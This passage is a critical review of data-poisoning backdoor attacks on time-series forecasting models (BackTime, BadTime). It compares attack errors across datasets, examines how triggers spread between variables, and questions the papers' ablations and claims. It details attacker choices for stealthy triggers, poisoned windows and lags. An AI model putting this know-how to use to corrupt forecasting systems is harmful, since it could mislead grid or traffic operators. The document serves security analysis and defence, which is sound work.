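Real series fluctuate rapidly, but the attack loss doesn't encourage the trigger to do the same. The normalisation loss penalises a trigger whose values don't cancel out, such as one that raises all four readings. This only loosely encourages realistic noise, because a flat trigger of all zeros also incurs no penalty, as does one with two low steps followed by two high ones. The weight $\lambda$ is 2,000 on the traffic and Weather data but 5 on ETTm1, probably because the squared errors are much smaller on ETTm1.

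The cap and the normalisation loss together may restrict the generator to a few trigger shapes. If most trigger values end up near the limit, they can cancel out only if two steps are near the top and two near the bottom, which allows six orderings. Lin and colleagues do not report how much the generated triggers differ from one another, but they suggest that the triggers may lack the diversity of real data. Two anomaly detectors mostly did little better than chance at finding the false stretches, but the normalisation loss's contribution to that result is unknown without a run that omits it.

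### BackTime against simpler triggers

Lin and colleagues ran the attack on five datasets (PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS08, Weather and ETTm1) at the default injection rates, with TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer as the victim models. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

They compared BackTime with clean training and with three other ways to make a trigger:

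- *Random* draws a trigger within the budget and reuses it at randomly selected timestamps.
- *Inverse* reverses the series in time and trains FEDformer to predict the past from the future. The attacker feeds it the target pattern and uses the output as the trigger.
- *Manhattan* finds the stretches of training data closest to the target pattern and copies the readings that came before them.

Triggers from Inverse and Manhattan may exceed the budget, which should favour them if larger triggers are easier to learn. The average attack errors over the three victims, with the cone-shaped pattern, were:

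| Dataset | Clean training | Random | Inverse | Manhattan | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 21.07 | 21.85 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 | 30.95 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 30.39 | 24.47 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 94.43 | 23.76 | 65.56 | 73.88 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 1.41 |

BackTime has the lowest average attack error on every dataset except PEMS04, where Inverse ties with it. On PEMS03, BackTime halves the clean model's attack error but raises the clean error by about 6%, from 17.27 to 18.23. Random triggers raise the clean error almost as much, to 18.05, so most of the damage to ordinary forecasts probably comes from having any false data in the training set. Lin and colleagues claim a 52.64% reduction for PEMS08, and a different way of averaging does not explain that figure, because the mean of the three victims'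 separate reductions is only 46%.

Much of BackTime's effect does not require its generator. Compared with the clean model, Random achieves three quarters of BackTime's reduction in attack error on PEMS03, 81% on PEMS04, 85% on ETTm1 and 90% on Weather, but only 31% on PEMS08. A forecasting model can evidently learn to associate an arbitrary repeated marker with a shape that always follows it. This depends on the model, though, as Random comes close to BackTime with FEDformer on PEMS03 but achieves nothing with TimesNet.

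Even the remaining difference is not entirely due to the generator, because Random also uses random timestamps. Lin and colleagues do not test the generator with random timestamps, or random triggers at BackTime's timestamps. Liu and colleagues later tested random triggers at BackTime's timestamps on PEMS03, and BackTime's lead was only 5% (22.04 against 23.26), compared with 20% in the original study. They also delayed the target pattern by varying amounts, so the smaller lead is only weak evidence that timestamp selection matters.

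The tie on PEMS04 hides large differences between victims:

| Victim on PEMS04 | Random | Inverse | Manhattan | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 46.27 | 33.56 | 38.55 | 25.66 |
| FEDformer | 16.67 | 20.52 | 25.89 | 25.92 |
| Autoformer | 27.08 | 24.43 | 28.41 | 26.94 |

In Lin and colleagues' own results for PEMS04, BackTime beats every baseline only with TimesNet, although they write that it does so with all three models. With FEDformer, the model on which the attacker tuned the triggers, BackTime is the weakest of the four attacks and far behind Random. With Autoformer, Inverse is better. Among the 15 pairs of dataset and victim model, the only other one where BackTime isn't the best attack is Autoformer on ETTm1, where Inverse leads by 0.01.

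The FEDformer result may partly reflect unstable training. The model's clean error on PEMS04 was 28.83 without poisoning and between 17.95 and 21.51 with it. One bad run out of three could change an average by several points.

### What later reruns found

Nguyen and colleagues reran Random and BackTime on three of the datasets before testing defences. They used the same injection rates and 12-step horizon but replaced Autoformer with SimpleTM.

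| Dataset | Random, Lin and colleagues | BackTime, Lin and colleagues | Random, Nguyen and colleagues | BackTime, Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 21.99 | 17.52 | 17.77 | 14.20 |
| Weather | 23.76 | 15.49 | 14.99 | 15.91 |
| ETTm1 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.81 |

On PEMS03, BackTime's error was 20% below Random's in both studies, so that result replicated well. On ETTm1, BackTime's lead grew from 11% to 24%, even though the graph has very few nodes. On Weather, Random went from trailing BackTime to doing slightly better.

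The change in victim models explains much of the disagreement on Weather. In the original study, Random's attack error with Autoformer was 36.01, about twice its error with the other two models. Without Autoformer, Random averages 17.6 and BackTime 15.4, so most of BackTime's original lead came from one model that the rerun left out.

The original Weather results are also the hardest to interpret. Lin and colleagues describe the data as hourly readings of 12 climate measures from U.S. locations over four years. But they list 21 variables and 52,696 time steps, too many for four years of hourly data, and they cite the website of a weather station in Jena, Germany. The clean error after BackTime's poisoning was oddly low (8.43, against 14.53 with Random), but Nguyen and colleagues got 10.77 and 11.21 in their rerun.

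Nguyen and colleagues also tested FreqBack-TSF on PEMS03. This attack, which they adapted from one on time-series classifiers, uses frequency analysis to optimise a single trigger and then applies it everywhere. Its attack error was 14.68, compared with 14.20 for BackTime and 17.77 for Random. Most of the improvement over Random therefore came from optimising the trigger, and recomputing it from each half hour of readings reduced the error by about another 3%. This comparison covers one dataset and doesn't isolate the graph's effect, but it's the closest these studies come to testing whether BackTime needs an adaptive trigger. Lin and colleagues vary the injection rates but don't remove any part of the generator to see what it contributes.

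A fixed trigger would also spare the attacker from collecting recent readings from over 100 sensors and running a network on them.

### From the surrogate to other victims

On PEMS03, the triggers tuned on FEDformer carried over to the other two victims. The remaining datasets allow a broader test of transfer. The table compares BackTime's attack error with Random's on the same victim:

| Dataset | FEDformer (also the surrogate) | Autoformer | TimesNet |
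|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 11% lower | 16% lower | 29% lower |
| PEMS04 | 55% higher | 1% lower | 45% lower |
| PEMS08 | 47% lower | 40% lower | 30% lower |
| Weather | 6% lower | 57% lower | 19% lower |
| ETTm1 | 13% lower | 8% lower | 13% lower |

An attacker who guesses the wrong architecture seems to lose little. If the triggers depended closely on the surrogate's architecture, FEDformer should show the largest improvements, but it clearly does so only on PEMS08 and has the worst result of the three on PEMS03, PEMS04 and Weather. On PEMS03 at least, though, FEDformer had less room to improve, because Random had already brought its attack error slightly below its clean error.

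Random is an inconsistent baseline. With FEDformer, its attack error was 15.70 on PEMS03 and 16.67 on PEMS04, but 31.35 on PEMS08, which is also traffic data. An unlucky draw of the trigger or timestamps could explain the gap, and would exaggerate BackTime's 47% improvement on PEMS08. The attack also used the same surrogate throughout. Repeating it with TimesNet as the surrogate would show whether the triggers transfer equally well in the other direction.

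### Other pattern shapes

The cone ends at the height where it began. Lin and colleagues also tried an upward trend, which ends higher than it began, and an up-and-down pattern, which ends lower. They tested these only with TimesNet on PEMS03.

| Pattern | Clean training | Random | Inverse | Manhattan | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 28.63 | 29.30 | 26.62 | 26.33 | 20.83 |
| Upward trend | 29.32 | 31.41 | 30.12 | 24.70 | 21.96 |
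| Up and down | 33.09 | 33.90 | 23.14 | 29.88 | 20.96 |

BackTime's error hardly changes with the pattern's shape, while Inverse and Manhattan each do well on one shape and poorly on another. Those two depend on what tends to come before a given shape in real traffic, so they may work only when that history is distinctive enough for the model to learn. BackTime tunes its trigger to the pattern and doesn't need such a history.

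All three patterns rise after their starting point. Lin and colleagues expect that turning them upside down would give similar results, but they did not test this. Traffic counts can't fall below zero, so the attacker might not be able to insert a falling pattern into data from a nearly empty road.

### More timestamps and more variables

Lin and colleagues also varied the two injection rates on PEMS03. Poisoning more timestamps steadily lowered the attack error, as expected when the model trains on more examples of the trigger and pattern together. Poisoning more variables lowered the error at first and then raised it.

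They suggest that two effects compete. More target variables add poisoned data, which makes the association easier to learn, but also complicate the relationships among those variables, which makes good triggers harder to find. The second effect is plausible because the generator has the same 64 hidden units however many variables it serves, and its graph can link every pair of them. As the graph grows, each trigger blends readings from more roads, so it may fit any one road less well.

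Averaging the attack error over the target variables could produce a similar curve, because a higher spatial rate changes which sensors are included. If the added sensors have larger or more erratic traffic, the average will rise even if the attack works as well as before on the original ones. Lin and colleagues could separate the two explanations by scoring the same small set of sensors at every rate. They could also run Random at each rate, since it has no graph to learn and should not perform worse as the relationships get more complicated.

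All of these results are for forecasts of 12 steps, which Xiang and colleagues give as the limit of attacks before BadTime.

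## How a trigger in one variable moves the forecast of another

BackTime puts its trigger in the same variables whose forecasts it changes, so its results don't show whether a trigger in one variable can change the forecast of another. An attacker may need this if, for example, they control one smart meter but want to change the load forecast for another part of the grid. An operator is also less likely to notice false readings in a variable whose own forecast looks normal. Whether such an attack is possible depends first on the victim model's architecture, because only some models use one variable's readings to forecast another.

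### The paths between variables

The survey *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) gives examples of variables that help to predict one another, such as traffic at connected locations and electricity demand in linked regions. To use such a relationship, a model must combine numbers from different variables, and it combines false readings in the same way as true ones.

In a graph network, the operation follows the links. Each layer recomputes a node's features from those of its neighbours:

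$$h_j^{(k+1)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in N(j)} e_{ij}\,h_i^{(k)}W^{(k)}\Big)$$

Here $h_j^{(k)}$ holds the features of node $j$ after $k$ layers, $N(j)$ is the set of nodes that feed into it, $e_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, $W^{(k)}$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Each layer carries a change one link further, so a false reading needs three layers to affect a sensor three links away. If the links come from a road map, training cannot add a path that the map lacks. If the model learns its own links, it can connect two distant roads directly.

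iTransformer uses attention across variables. It turns each variable's whole input window into one list of features, then computes, for every variable it forecasts, how much weight to give each of the others. *PRELUDE* (2026) calls these learned "reading weights". They depend on the current input, so a trigger can change both what a variable contributes and how much weight the contribution gets.

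Some models combine variables with simpler mixing layers. TSMixer transposes the table of readings so that ordinary fully connected layers can run across variables as well as across time (*CrossLinear*, 2025). TimesNet, the model in BadTime's ablations, mixes variables earlier, in its first layer, which merges the readings of all variables at neighbouring time steps into a single list of features. The variables separate again only at the output, so every variable can influence every forecast.

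A model may have a path from one variable to another without using it much. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes whether two variables are statistically related, whether one helps predict the other, and whether a trained model relies on it. Direct interventions confirmed that strong neural forecasters do use other variables, but the models' rankings of variable importance agreed little with measured usefulness or with one another. An attacker who uses correlations in the data to choose which variable to put the trigger in could therefore choose badly, and a variable that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

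An attacker can poison the training data to strengthen a path from one variable to another's forecast that would have stayed weak with clean data, provided the architecture has that path.

### Models that forecast each variable separately

Channel-independent models have no such path. They treat a multivariate forecast as a collection of one-variable tasks, as *What If We Let Forecasting Forget?* (2026) puts it, and usually apply the same weights $\theta$ to each:

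$$\hat y_j=f_\theta(x_j)\quad\text{for every } j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial \hat y_j}{\partial x_i}=0\quad\text{for } i\neq j$$

A trigger in one meter does not change the forecast for any other meter. The meters share the weights $\theta$, but live readings can't change $\theta$ once training ends.

The shared weights still matter during training because every variable's windows train the same function. An attacker who poisons the history of one meter may therefore teach the model to respond to the trigger in any meter. Corrupting a single data supplier might then be enough to plant the backdoor for every meter, although the attacker would still need live access to the series whose forecast they want to change. The attack would also be harder to limit to one meter. The model processes one series at a time and can distinguish meters only by their readings, so the trigger might change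 the forecast of any variable that contains it. This follows from the architecture, but the three attack papers don't test it.

Operators already have reasons to use channel-independent models, which forecast each variable separately. *HPMixer* (2026) names PatchTST and CycleNet as examples of such models, and *STELLA* (2025) notes that empirical studies have found strong gains from channel independence. Models that combine variables often overfit to spurious correlations and pick up noise from irrelevant variables, according to *Multivariate Time Series Forecasting needs Cross Variable Loss* (2026). However, *Channel-Dependent State Space Model for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that channel-independent models ignore any real dependencies between variables.

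Channel independence only protects against triggers placed in other variables. It gives no structural protection against BackTime, because that attack doesn't need a path between variables.

Some recent models limit how variables influence each other's forecasts without removing that influence. DUET groups similar variables and filters out the rest, and the model in *What If We Let Forecasting Forget?* limits how much information can flow between variables. Both would probably block weak connections but keep the strong ones, which an attacker would want to use. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* uses, as a test, a design that is more promising for security. It freezes a channel-independent forecast and lets other variables add only a bounded correction. The bound would also limit how far a trigger in another variable could move the target's forecast.

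### What test-time attacks show about spread

Three studies from 2021 and 2022 used test-time attacks to measure how false readings spread through models trained on clean data.

The study with the strictest separation is by Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, who did not allow the attacker to touch the target series at all. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

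$$\min_\delta\;\big\|\mathbb{E}[\chi(z)\mid x+\delta]-t_{adv}\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_{\max}\le\eta,\;\; s(\delta)\le\kappa,\;\; \delta^{I}=0$$

Here $z$ is the forecast, $\chi$ picks out the part the attacker cares about, and $t_{adv}$ is the value the attacker wants. The constraints limit the size of each change to $\eta$ and the number of altered series, $s(\delta)$, to $\kappa$. The last one leaves the target series, $I$, unchanged. The victim was DeepVAR, a recurrent network that forecasts ten series jointly as a probability distribution. The table gives its weighted quantile loss, an error measure for probabilistic forecasts, under the simpler of two attacks:

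| Limit on altered series | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.285 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.215 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.277 |
| 7 | 0.669 | 0.362 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 0.464 |

On the electricity data, altering one other series raised the loss by 20%, and altering five doubled it. On the traffic data, altering one or three series had no effect. The traffic attack targeted two series and two time steps, rather than one of each as in the electricity attack, so the difference in results doesn't necessarily mean that roads depend on one another less than electricity customers do.

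Liu and colleagues also fed DeepVAR a perturbation designed to mislead a one-variable model about series 5. It raised the loss on series 1 from 0.288 to 0.322, while a perturbation of series 5 designed to affect series 1 raised it to 0.390. False readings that mislead a model about their own series therefore affect forecasts of other series only weakly, and an attacker who wants a stronger effect has to optimise for it.

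Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, altered a single sensor's readings to attack graph models that forecast traffic speed. To choose the sensor, they applied a fixed perturbation to each candidate alone and counted how many sensors' forecasts were then off by more than 5 km/h. They took the candidate with the highest count and computed changes to its readings that pushed the forecasts towards the opposite of current conditions, such as free flow on a congested road.

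The test data came from 200 detectors, and the attack could change a speed by up to about 15 km/h. Across three graph models, the average percentage error rose by 15.2% to 16.7% of its original value. The damage clearly spread to other sensors, since the forecasts for 17 to 22 sensors got worse by more than 30% and at most one of those was the attacked sensor. One sensor on the same highway was badly affected, while another, which seemed to depend mainly on its own neighbours, was affected much less.

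Both the sensor and the perturbation mattered. Random noise of the same scale at the same sensor raised the error by no more than 2.3%. The most obvious target, the sensor with the most neighbours, was a poor one, as the optimised attack there raised the error by only 4.5% to 5.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that graph models average over neighbouring sensors, which makes a well-connected sensor more robust.

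With more sensors, the choice of which to attack matters less. In the 2022 traffic study, Liu and colleagues roughly tripled the average error by perturbing 10% of 325 sensors. Choosing the sensors at random gave an error of 5.90 instead of 6.13. Those averages include the attacked sensors, so they mix direct damage with spread. A separate example from one morning peak gives a figure for each: the attacked sensors lost 60.4% of their accuracy, and neighbouring sensors lost up to 47.23%.

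The same study derives an upper limit on the spread. If $Z$ is the model's output on the clean input and $Z'$ its output under attack, then

$$\|Z-Z'\|_2^2\;\le\;(\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\,\varepsilon^2\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is now the number of attacked sensors, $\varepsilon$ limits the change at each, $C$ is the largest number of links at any sensor, and $L$ is the number of layers. $\lambda$ and $\beta$ limit how much the weights and the nonlinear function can amplify a change. When $\lambda\beta C$ is greater than 1, each extra layer multiplies the limit. This describes the worst case only, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that the best-connected sensor made a weak entry point.

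These results show that ordinary training leaves substantial paths between variables, but not that a short, fixed trigger can use those paths to impose a whole shape on another variable's forecast, as a backdoor would have to.

### How BadTime chooses which variables to poison

BadTime splits its trigger into equal fragments and writes each into a different variable. The attacker runs the training and chooses which variables carry the fragments and where each one goes in the input window.

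Xiang and colleagues give two reasons for spreading the trigger. A strange forecast prompts people to inspect that variable's inputs first, and a trigger concentrated in one variable makes a longer disturbance there. To find suitable variables, they use a graph attention network, which assigns a weight to each link in a graph. The graph connects every variable to every other and to itself. Each of the network's four attention heads (parallel sets of weights) first reduces variable $i$'s standardised training series $h_i$ to a single number, $s_i=Wh_i$. It then scores the link from $i$ to $j$ and normalises the scores over all sources:

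$$e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(a_1s_i+a_2s_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k\exp(e_{kj})}$$

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are parameters. The influence of variable $i$ is its average weight over the four heads, $\bar\alpha_{ij}$, added up over the target variables $V_t$:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(i)=\sum_{j\in V_t}\bar\alpha_{ij}$$

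The attacker poisons the variables with the highest influence, two by default. The step takes at most 0.22 seconds, even for 321 variables.

This score probably does not measure what its name suggests. For a given target $j$, the term $a_2s_j$ is the same for every candidate, and both LeakyReLU and the exponential increase with their input, so each head ranks the candidates by $a_1s_i$ alone, in the same order for every target. The target can still affect the final order somewhat when the four heads are averaged, because it changes how sharply each head separates the candidates. But the formula does not compare the candidate's series with the target's, whereas BackTime's graph compares them directly using cosine similarity.

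Xiang and colleagues also describe no training objective for the network, and say that the weights come from a single forward pass. If the parameters keep their random starting values, the ranking is largely arbitrary. Even a trained network would measure a property of the data, not of the victim model. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* found disagreements between models, which suggests that the two properties can differ a lot.

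### How BadTime places each fragment

BackTime puts its trigger at the very end of the input window. Xiang and colleagues argue that one variable often affects another after a delay, as when a change in temperature affects electricity demand several hours later. For each poisoned variable $v_i$, they look for the delay, or lag, at which its readings best match the target's later readings:

$$\delta^*_{v_i}=\arg\max_{\delta\in[L,\,\delta_{\max}]}\;\sum_{v_j\in V_t}\sum_t \mathrm{Corr}\big(X^{v_i}[t:t+t_{IN}-\delta],\;X^{v_j}[t+\delta:t+t_{IN}]\big)$$

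$L$ is now the length of a fragment, $\delta_{\max}$ is the longest lag considered, and Corr is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion. The sum runs over all input windows in the data.

Take one window of eight hours, with these invented readings:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
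| Demand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For a lag of two hours, the formula compares temperature in hours 1 to 6 with demand in hours 3 to 8. The two stretches are identical, so the correlation is 1. A lag of one hour gives 0.22 and a lag of three gives 0.07, so the best lag is two. If the forecast starts at hour 9, the attacker starts the temperature fragment at hour 7.

BadTime's default window has 96 steps, each fragment has 14, and the search covers lags from 14 to 50 steps. If the best lag were 20 on hourly data, the fragment would start 20 hours before the forecast, and six genuine readings would follow it. Its first value would line up with the first forecast step and its last with the 14th. The target pattern lasts 52 steps, so the lag accounts for only about the first quarter of it. The model has to learn the rest of the association from the poisoned examples.

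The search also can't test lags shorter than a fragment, which rules out delays of a few hours like the one in the temperature example. It picks the highest correlation, not the strongest in either direction, so it misses a variable that reliably falls before the target rises. And a high correlation may not reflect a delayed effect. Electricity load repeats daily, so on hourly data the best lag may be 24 or 48 for nearly any pair of variables. For the same reason, the search won't always return BackTime's placement when the association is immediate, so that placement isn't quite the special case Xiang and colleagues claim. Two series that rise and fall together every day can match better at a lag of 24 than at 14.

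### What the ablations measure

Xiang and colleagues tested both choices on ETTh1, which has seven variables, with TimesNet as the victim. Each version of BadTime ran with three random seeds, and the table gives means and standard deviations:

| Version | Attack error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training (one run) | 0.781 | 0.424 |
| Full BadTime | 0.312 ± 0.026 | 0.437 ± 0.003 |
| Fragments at random positions | 0.435 ± 0.036 | 0.427 ± 0.003 |
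| Fragments at the end of the window | 0.445 ± 0.032 | 0.434 ± 0.004 |
| Randomly chosen variables | 0.589 ± 0.092 | 0.490 ± 0.056 |

Placing the trigger fragments by lag clearly helps in this setting. Moving them away from the chosen positions raised the attack error by about 40%, several times the variation between seeds, and the end of the window was no better than a random position. But the lag also determines which past readings supply the trigger's starting values, so part of the gain might come from a better starting point. The experiment also doesn't show that the chosen positions work because one variable has a delayed effect on another.

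Choosing the variables at random raised BadTime's attack error by 89%, more than any other change to the method. Xiang and colleagues conclude that random selection spreads the trigger over variables with little influence on the target. But they also observe that the attention score typically selects the target variable itself, and in their plotted examples on ETTh1, part of the trigger is in the target. A random pair out of seven variables leaves out a given target five times out of seven. The increase in error may therefore come mostly from leaving out the target, in which case the ablation is weak evidence of whether the score selects useful variables besides the target.

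A test with different numbers of poisoned variables supports the same conclusion. The attack error was 0.363 with one poisoned variable and 0.336 with two in the matching run, compared with 0.781 for the clean model. If the one variable was the target, which seems likely from an observation by Xiang and colleagues, an attack that doesn't cross between variables achieves 94% of the two-variable attack's reduction in error. The remaining difference is about the size of the variation between seeds. With three, four and five poisoned variables, the error rose to 0.401, 0.440 and 0.448. Xiang and colleagues attribute this rise to shorter trigger fragments, since the trigger's total length stays the same.

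This also weakens the case for stealth, because an operator who inspects the inputs of the variable with the strange forecast would be looking at 14 of the 28 false readings. The attacker would also need access to the target's own meter, which a trigger in other variables was supposed to make unnecessary.

Xiang and colleagues report no test in which only non-target variables carry the trigger. The closest are the runs that place it in randomly selected variables. If each of the three runs drew its own pair, at least one almost certainly left out the target. The published spread implies that even the worst run had an attack error of no more than about 0.72, which is below the clean model's 0.781, so a trigger in other variables may have had some effect. But a model that can't connect the pattern to a trigger might instead shift all its forecasts towards the pattern, because a tenth of its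 training windows contain it. This would lower the attack error and raise the clean error, and the clean error did rise, from 0.437 to 0.490.

Another experiment also suggests that a trigger in one variable may affect the forecast of another. Xiang and colleagues raised the number of target variables to five and, by their stated protocol, kept the number of poisoned variables at two, so at least three targets carried no trigger. If those three had stayed at the clean model's 0.781 while the other two reached 0.336, the average attack error would have been 0.60. The reported value is lower, at 0.512. However, the calculation assumes that all five variables normally lie equally far from the pattern, and the published 0.781 is for only one of them.

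A direct test would keep the trigger out of the target variables and measure how far the poisoned model's forecast is from the attacker's pattern, both with and without the trigger. Only the difference between the two measurements would count as propagation. A useful control would be to run the standard attack on a channel-independent victim, which processes each variable separately, since any effect there has to come from the trigger fragment in the target's own series. One of BadTime's six victims, TimeMixer, may have been an unintended control of this kind. Its public code includes a channel-independent option, and Xiang and colleagues don't say whether they used it. BadTime's average attack error was 0.237 on TimeMixer and 0.265 on TimesNet, so if the option was on, the attack had no higher error on TimeMixer than on TimesNet despite having no path between variables.

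## What a longer prediction horizon changes

BackTime's target pattern covers 35 minutes of a one-hour traffic forecast. Xiang and colleagues designed BadTime for forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, or four to 30 days on the hourly ETTh1 data. The attacker falsifies 14 hours of readings in each of two variables and wants the forecast to follow a chosen shape for days or weeks. Xiang and colleagues say this is difficult because a short trigger's influence fades over hundreds of forecast steps and because, at a low poisoning rate, the false values are a tiny part of the training data.

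### Why a short trigger might fade

Long-horizon models usually output the whole forecast in one pass, without feeding each predicted step back in to get the next, so the trigger's influence doesn't automatically decay from step to step. The model learns how much each future step should depend on each part of the input. Training on clean data does little to connect 14 unusual hours with the load three weeks later, because daily and weekly cycles predict that load better. The poisoned examples have to create this connection, while the far more numerous clean examples work against it.

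To handle longer horizons, BadTime spreads the trigger over several variables, places each fragment at an estimated lag, starts the trigger from real data and keeps adjusting it as the model trains. *Mind the Intention* attributes BadTime's longer reach to its careful choice of poisoning positions. Xiang and colleagues ran all of BadTime's ablations at 96 steps, so the results show what strengthens the attack at that length but can't confirm this explanation or show what keeps the attack working at 720 steps.

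### How small the false part is

The default pattern covers the first 52 of 96 forecast steps on one target variable. With seven variables, a training sample has 672 values to predict, of which 52 are false. If the attacker poisons 10% of the samples, the false share of all the values the model learns to predict is

$$\frac{52}{96}\times\frac{1}{7}\times 0.10 \approx 0.0077$$

or 0.77%. The share falls as the number of variables grows:

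| Dataset | Variables | False share of a poisoned sample | False share of all targets at 10% poisoning | At 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 7 | 7.7% | 0.77% | 0.077% |
| Weather | 21 | 2.6% | 0.26% | 0.026% |
| Electricity | 321 | 0.17% | 0.017% | 0.0017% |

These shares are for a single target variable, as in all of BadTime's main experiments. If the attacker targeted a tenth of the variables, about 5% of a poisoned sample would be false.

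Learning such a rare pattern does little to reduce a model's training error. If the model's ordinary forecasts lie one standard deviation from the pattern, ignoring the trigger would add about 0.008 to the average training error on ETTh1, where the clean test error is 0.424. On Electricity it would add less than 0.0002.

The signal becomes very sparse when the attacker targets one variable among many, whatever the length of the forecast. Xiang and colleagues lengthen the pattern along with the forecast, so it always fills about 55% of the horizon and the shares in the table are much the same at 720 steps. BackTime's pattern fills 58% of its 12 steps. The false share of a BackTime sample is larger, at 17%, because the attacker targets 30% of the variables. But at BackTime's 3% injection rate, the samples where the trigger comes right before the forecast and the forecast contains the whole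 pattern contribute only about 0.5% of all targets, which is less than BadTime's 0.77% on ETTh1.

### Windows that agree with the pattern and windows that contradict it

BadTime first decides which training windows to poison. For each window, it measures the distance between the target variables' true future and the pattern $p$:

$$d(t)=\big\|X^{V_t}[t:t+t_{PTN}]-p\big\|_2$$

For a hypothetical four-step pattern of 0, 1, 2, 1, a true future of 0, 1, 1, 1 is at a distance of 1 from the pattern, and a true future of 2, 1, 0, 1 is at a distance of 2.83. BadTime poisons some of the windows with the smallest distances and some with the largest, but none in the middle of the ranking.

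Windows that resemble the pattern need only a subtle trigger, because their histories already lead to something similar. But if the attacker used only these windows, the model could learn to forecast the pattern from the histories and ignore the trigger. Windows that contradict the pattern force the model to rely on the trigger, because nothing else in the input predicts the pattern. An attacker who used only those would risk the model associating the pattern with whatever their histories have in common instead.

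Xiang and colleagues tested different mixtures on ETTh1 with TimesNet, using three random seeds:

| Share of poisoned windows that resemble the pattern | Attack error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 ± 0.030 |
| 25% | 0.307 ± 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.300 ± 0.018 |
| 75% | 0.317 ± 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.372 ± 0.007 |
| Windows chosen at random | 0.408 ± 0.008 |

An even mixture of similar and contradicting windows clearly beats similar windows alone. It beats contradicting windows alone by only about as much as results vary between seeds, so the similar windows may add little to the attack's accuracy. *Mind the Intention*, which ranks windows by the operating cost they would cause in a power network, reports compatible results. Samples that naturally led to high costs helped training, but using only those could unbalance it, and the most dissimilar samples were critical for teaching the model the link to the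 trigger.

The result for random selection is harder to explain. Xiang and colleagues attribute the benefit to controlling the ratio, but random selection did worse than either extreme, neither of which contains a mixture. Random windows are mostly ordinary ones, so the advantage may come from avoiding the middle of the ranking. It is unclear why this would help, because the attacker wants the trigger to work in ordinary conditions too.

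### Separate losses for the separate parts

To keep the clean data from drowning out the pattern, BadTime trains the model on three separate losses:

$$L_{model}=\alpha_1L_{clean}+\alpha_2L_{target}+\alpha_3L_{other}$$

$L_{clean}$ measures the error on clean windows. $L_{target}$ measures the error on the target variables of poisoned windows, compared with the pattern followed by the true future. $L_{other}$ measures the error on the remaining variables of those windows, compared with the true future. Each loss is the sum of the squared and absolute errors, averaged over its own group of windows.

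Because of the separate averaging, poisoning fewer windows doesn't reduce the pattern's weight in the total. This probably helps explain why Xiang and colleagues found the attack still effective on ETTh1 with TimesNet when they poisoned only 1% of the training samples. They plot that result as a curve and don't state the error. The training set has about 8,450 windows, so 1% is roughly 84. Those may come from only a few episodes. BadTime ranks windows by comparing 52 steps of each with the pattern, and neighbouring windows share 51 of those steps, so they tend to rank close together.

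When Xiang and colleagues merged the three losses, they found that the model did not respond to the trigger at low poisoning rates. Their ablation with the standard objective also produced a weaker attack, which they attribute to clean samples dominating training. But as written, the standard objective also averages clean and poisoned samples separately, so it should give the two groups equal weight at any poisoning rate. Their explanation fits only if the code averaged over all samples together. If it did not, the ablation mainly measures the benefit of separating the target variable from the others.

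Two other results suggest that sparsity is no longer the main obstacle once the losses are separate. BadTime reduces the attack error by a larger proportion on Electricity than on ETTh1, even though the false share of a poisoned sample is 46 times smaller on Electricity. Raising the number of target variables on ETTh1 from one to five increases the false share from 7.7% to 39%, yet the attack error rises from 0.336 to 0.512.

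The weights need tuning for each combination of dataset and model. Xiang and colleagues raise the weight of any objective that lags until both the attack and the ordinary forecasts are acceptable. On ETTh1 with TimesNet, they settled on $\alpha_2=0.4$ for the model and a weight of 15 on the target loss when adjusting the trigger.

### A trigger that starts as real data

BadTime takes its first trigger from the training set. It finds the window whose true future is closest to the pattern, then copies the readings that preceded that future in each poisoned variable, at the lag chosen for that variable. The Manhattan baseline in the BackTime experiments uses much the same idea but stops there. BadTime goes on to adjust the trigger every few epochs while holding the model fixed, using the loss

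$$L_{trigger}=\beta_1L_{target}+\beta_2L_{other}+\beta_3L_{smooth}+\beta_4L_{range}$$

The smoothness penalty applies when two successive trigger values differ by more than 0.8, and it grows with the square of the excess. For example, a step of 1.0 adds 0.04 before averaging. The range penalty applies when a trigger value falls outside the range of readings for the variable that carries it.

These limits are much looser than BackTime's. BackTime's trigger can move at most 0.2 standard deviations from the last genuine reading. BadTime's can use the variable's whole historical range without a penalty, and can exceed it if the gain in attack accuracy is large enough. A larger trigger is probably easier for a model to learn, so some of BadTime's advantage may come from its looser limits.

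The ablations on ETTh1 separate the starting point from the later adjustment:

| Trigger | Attack error | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
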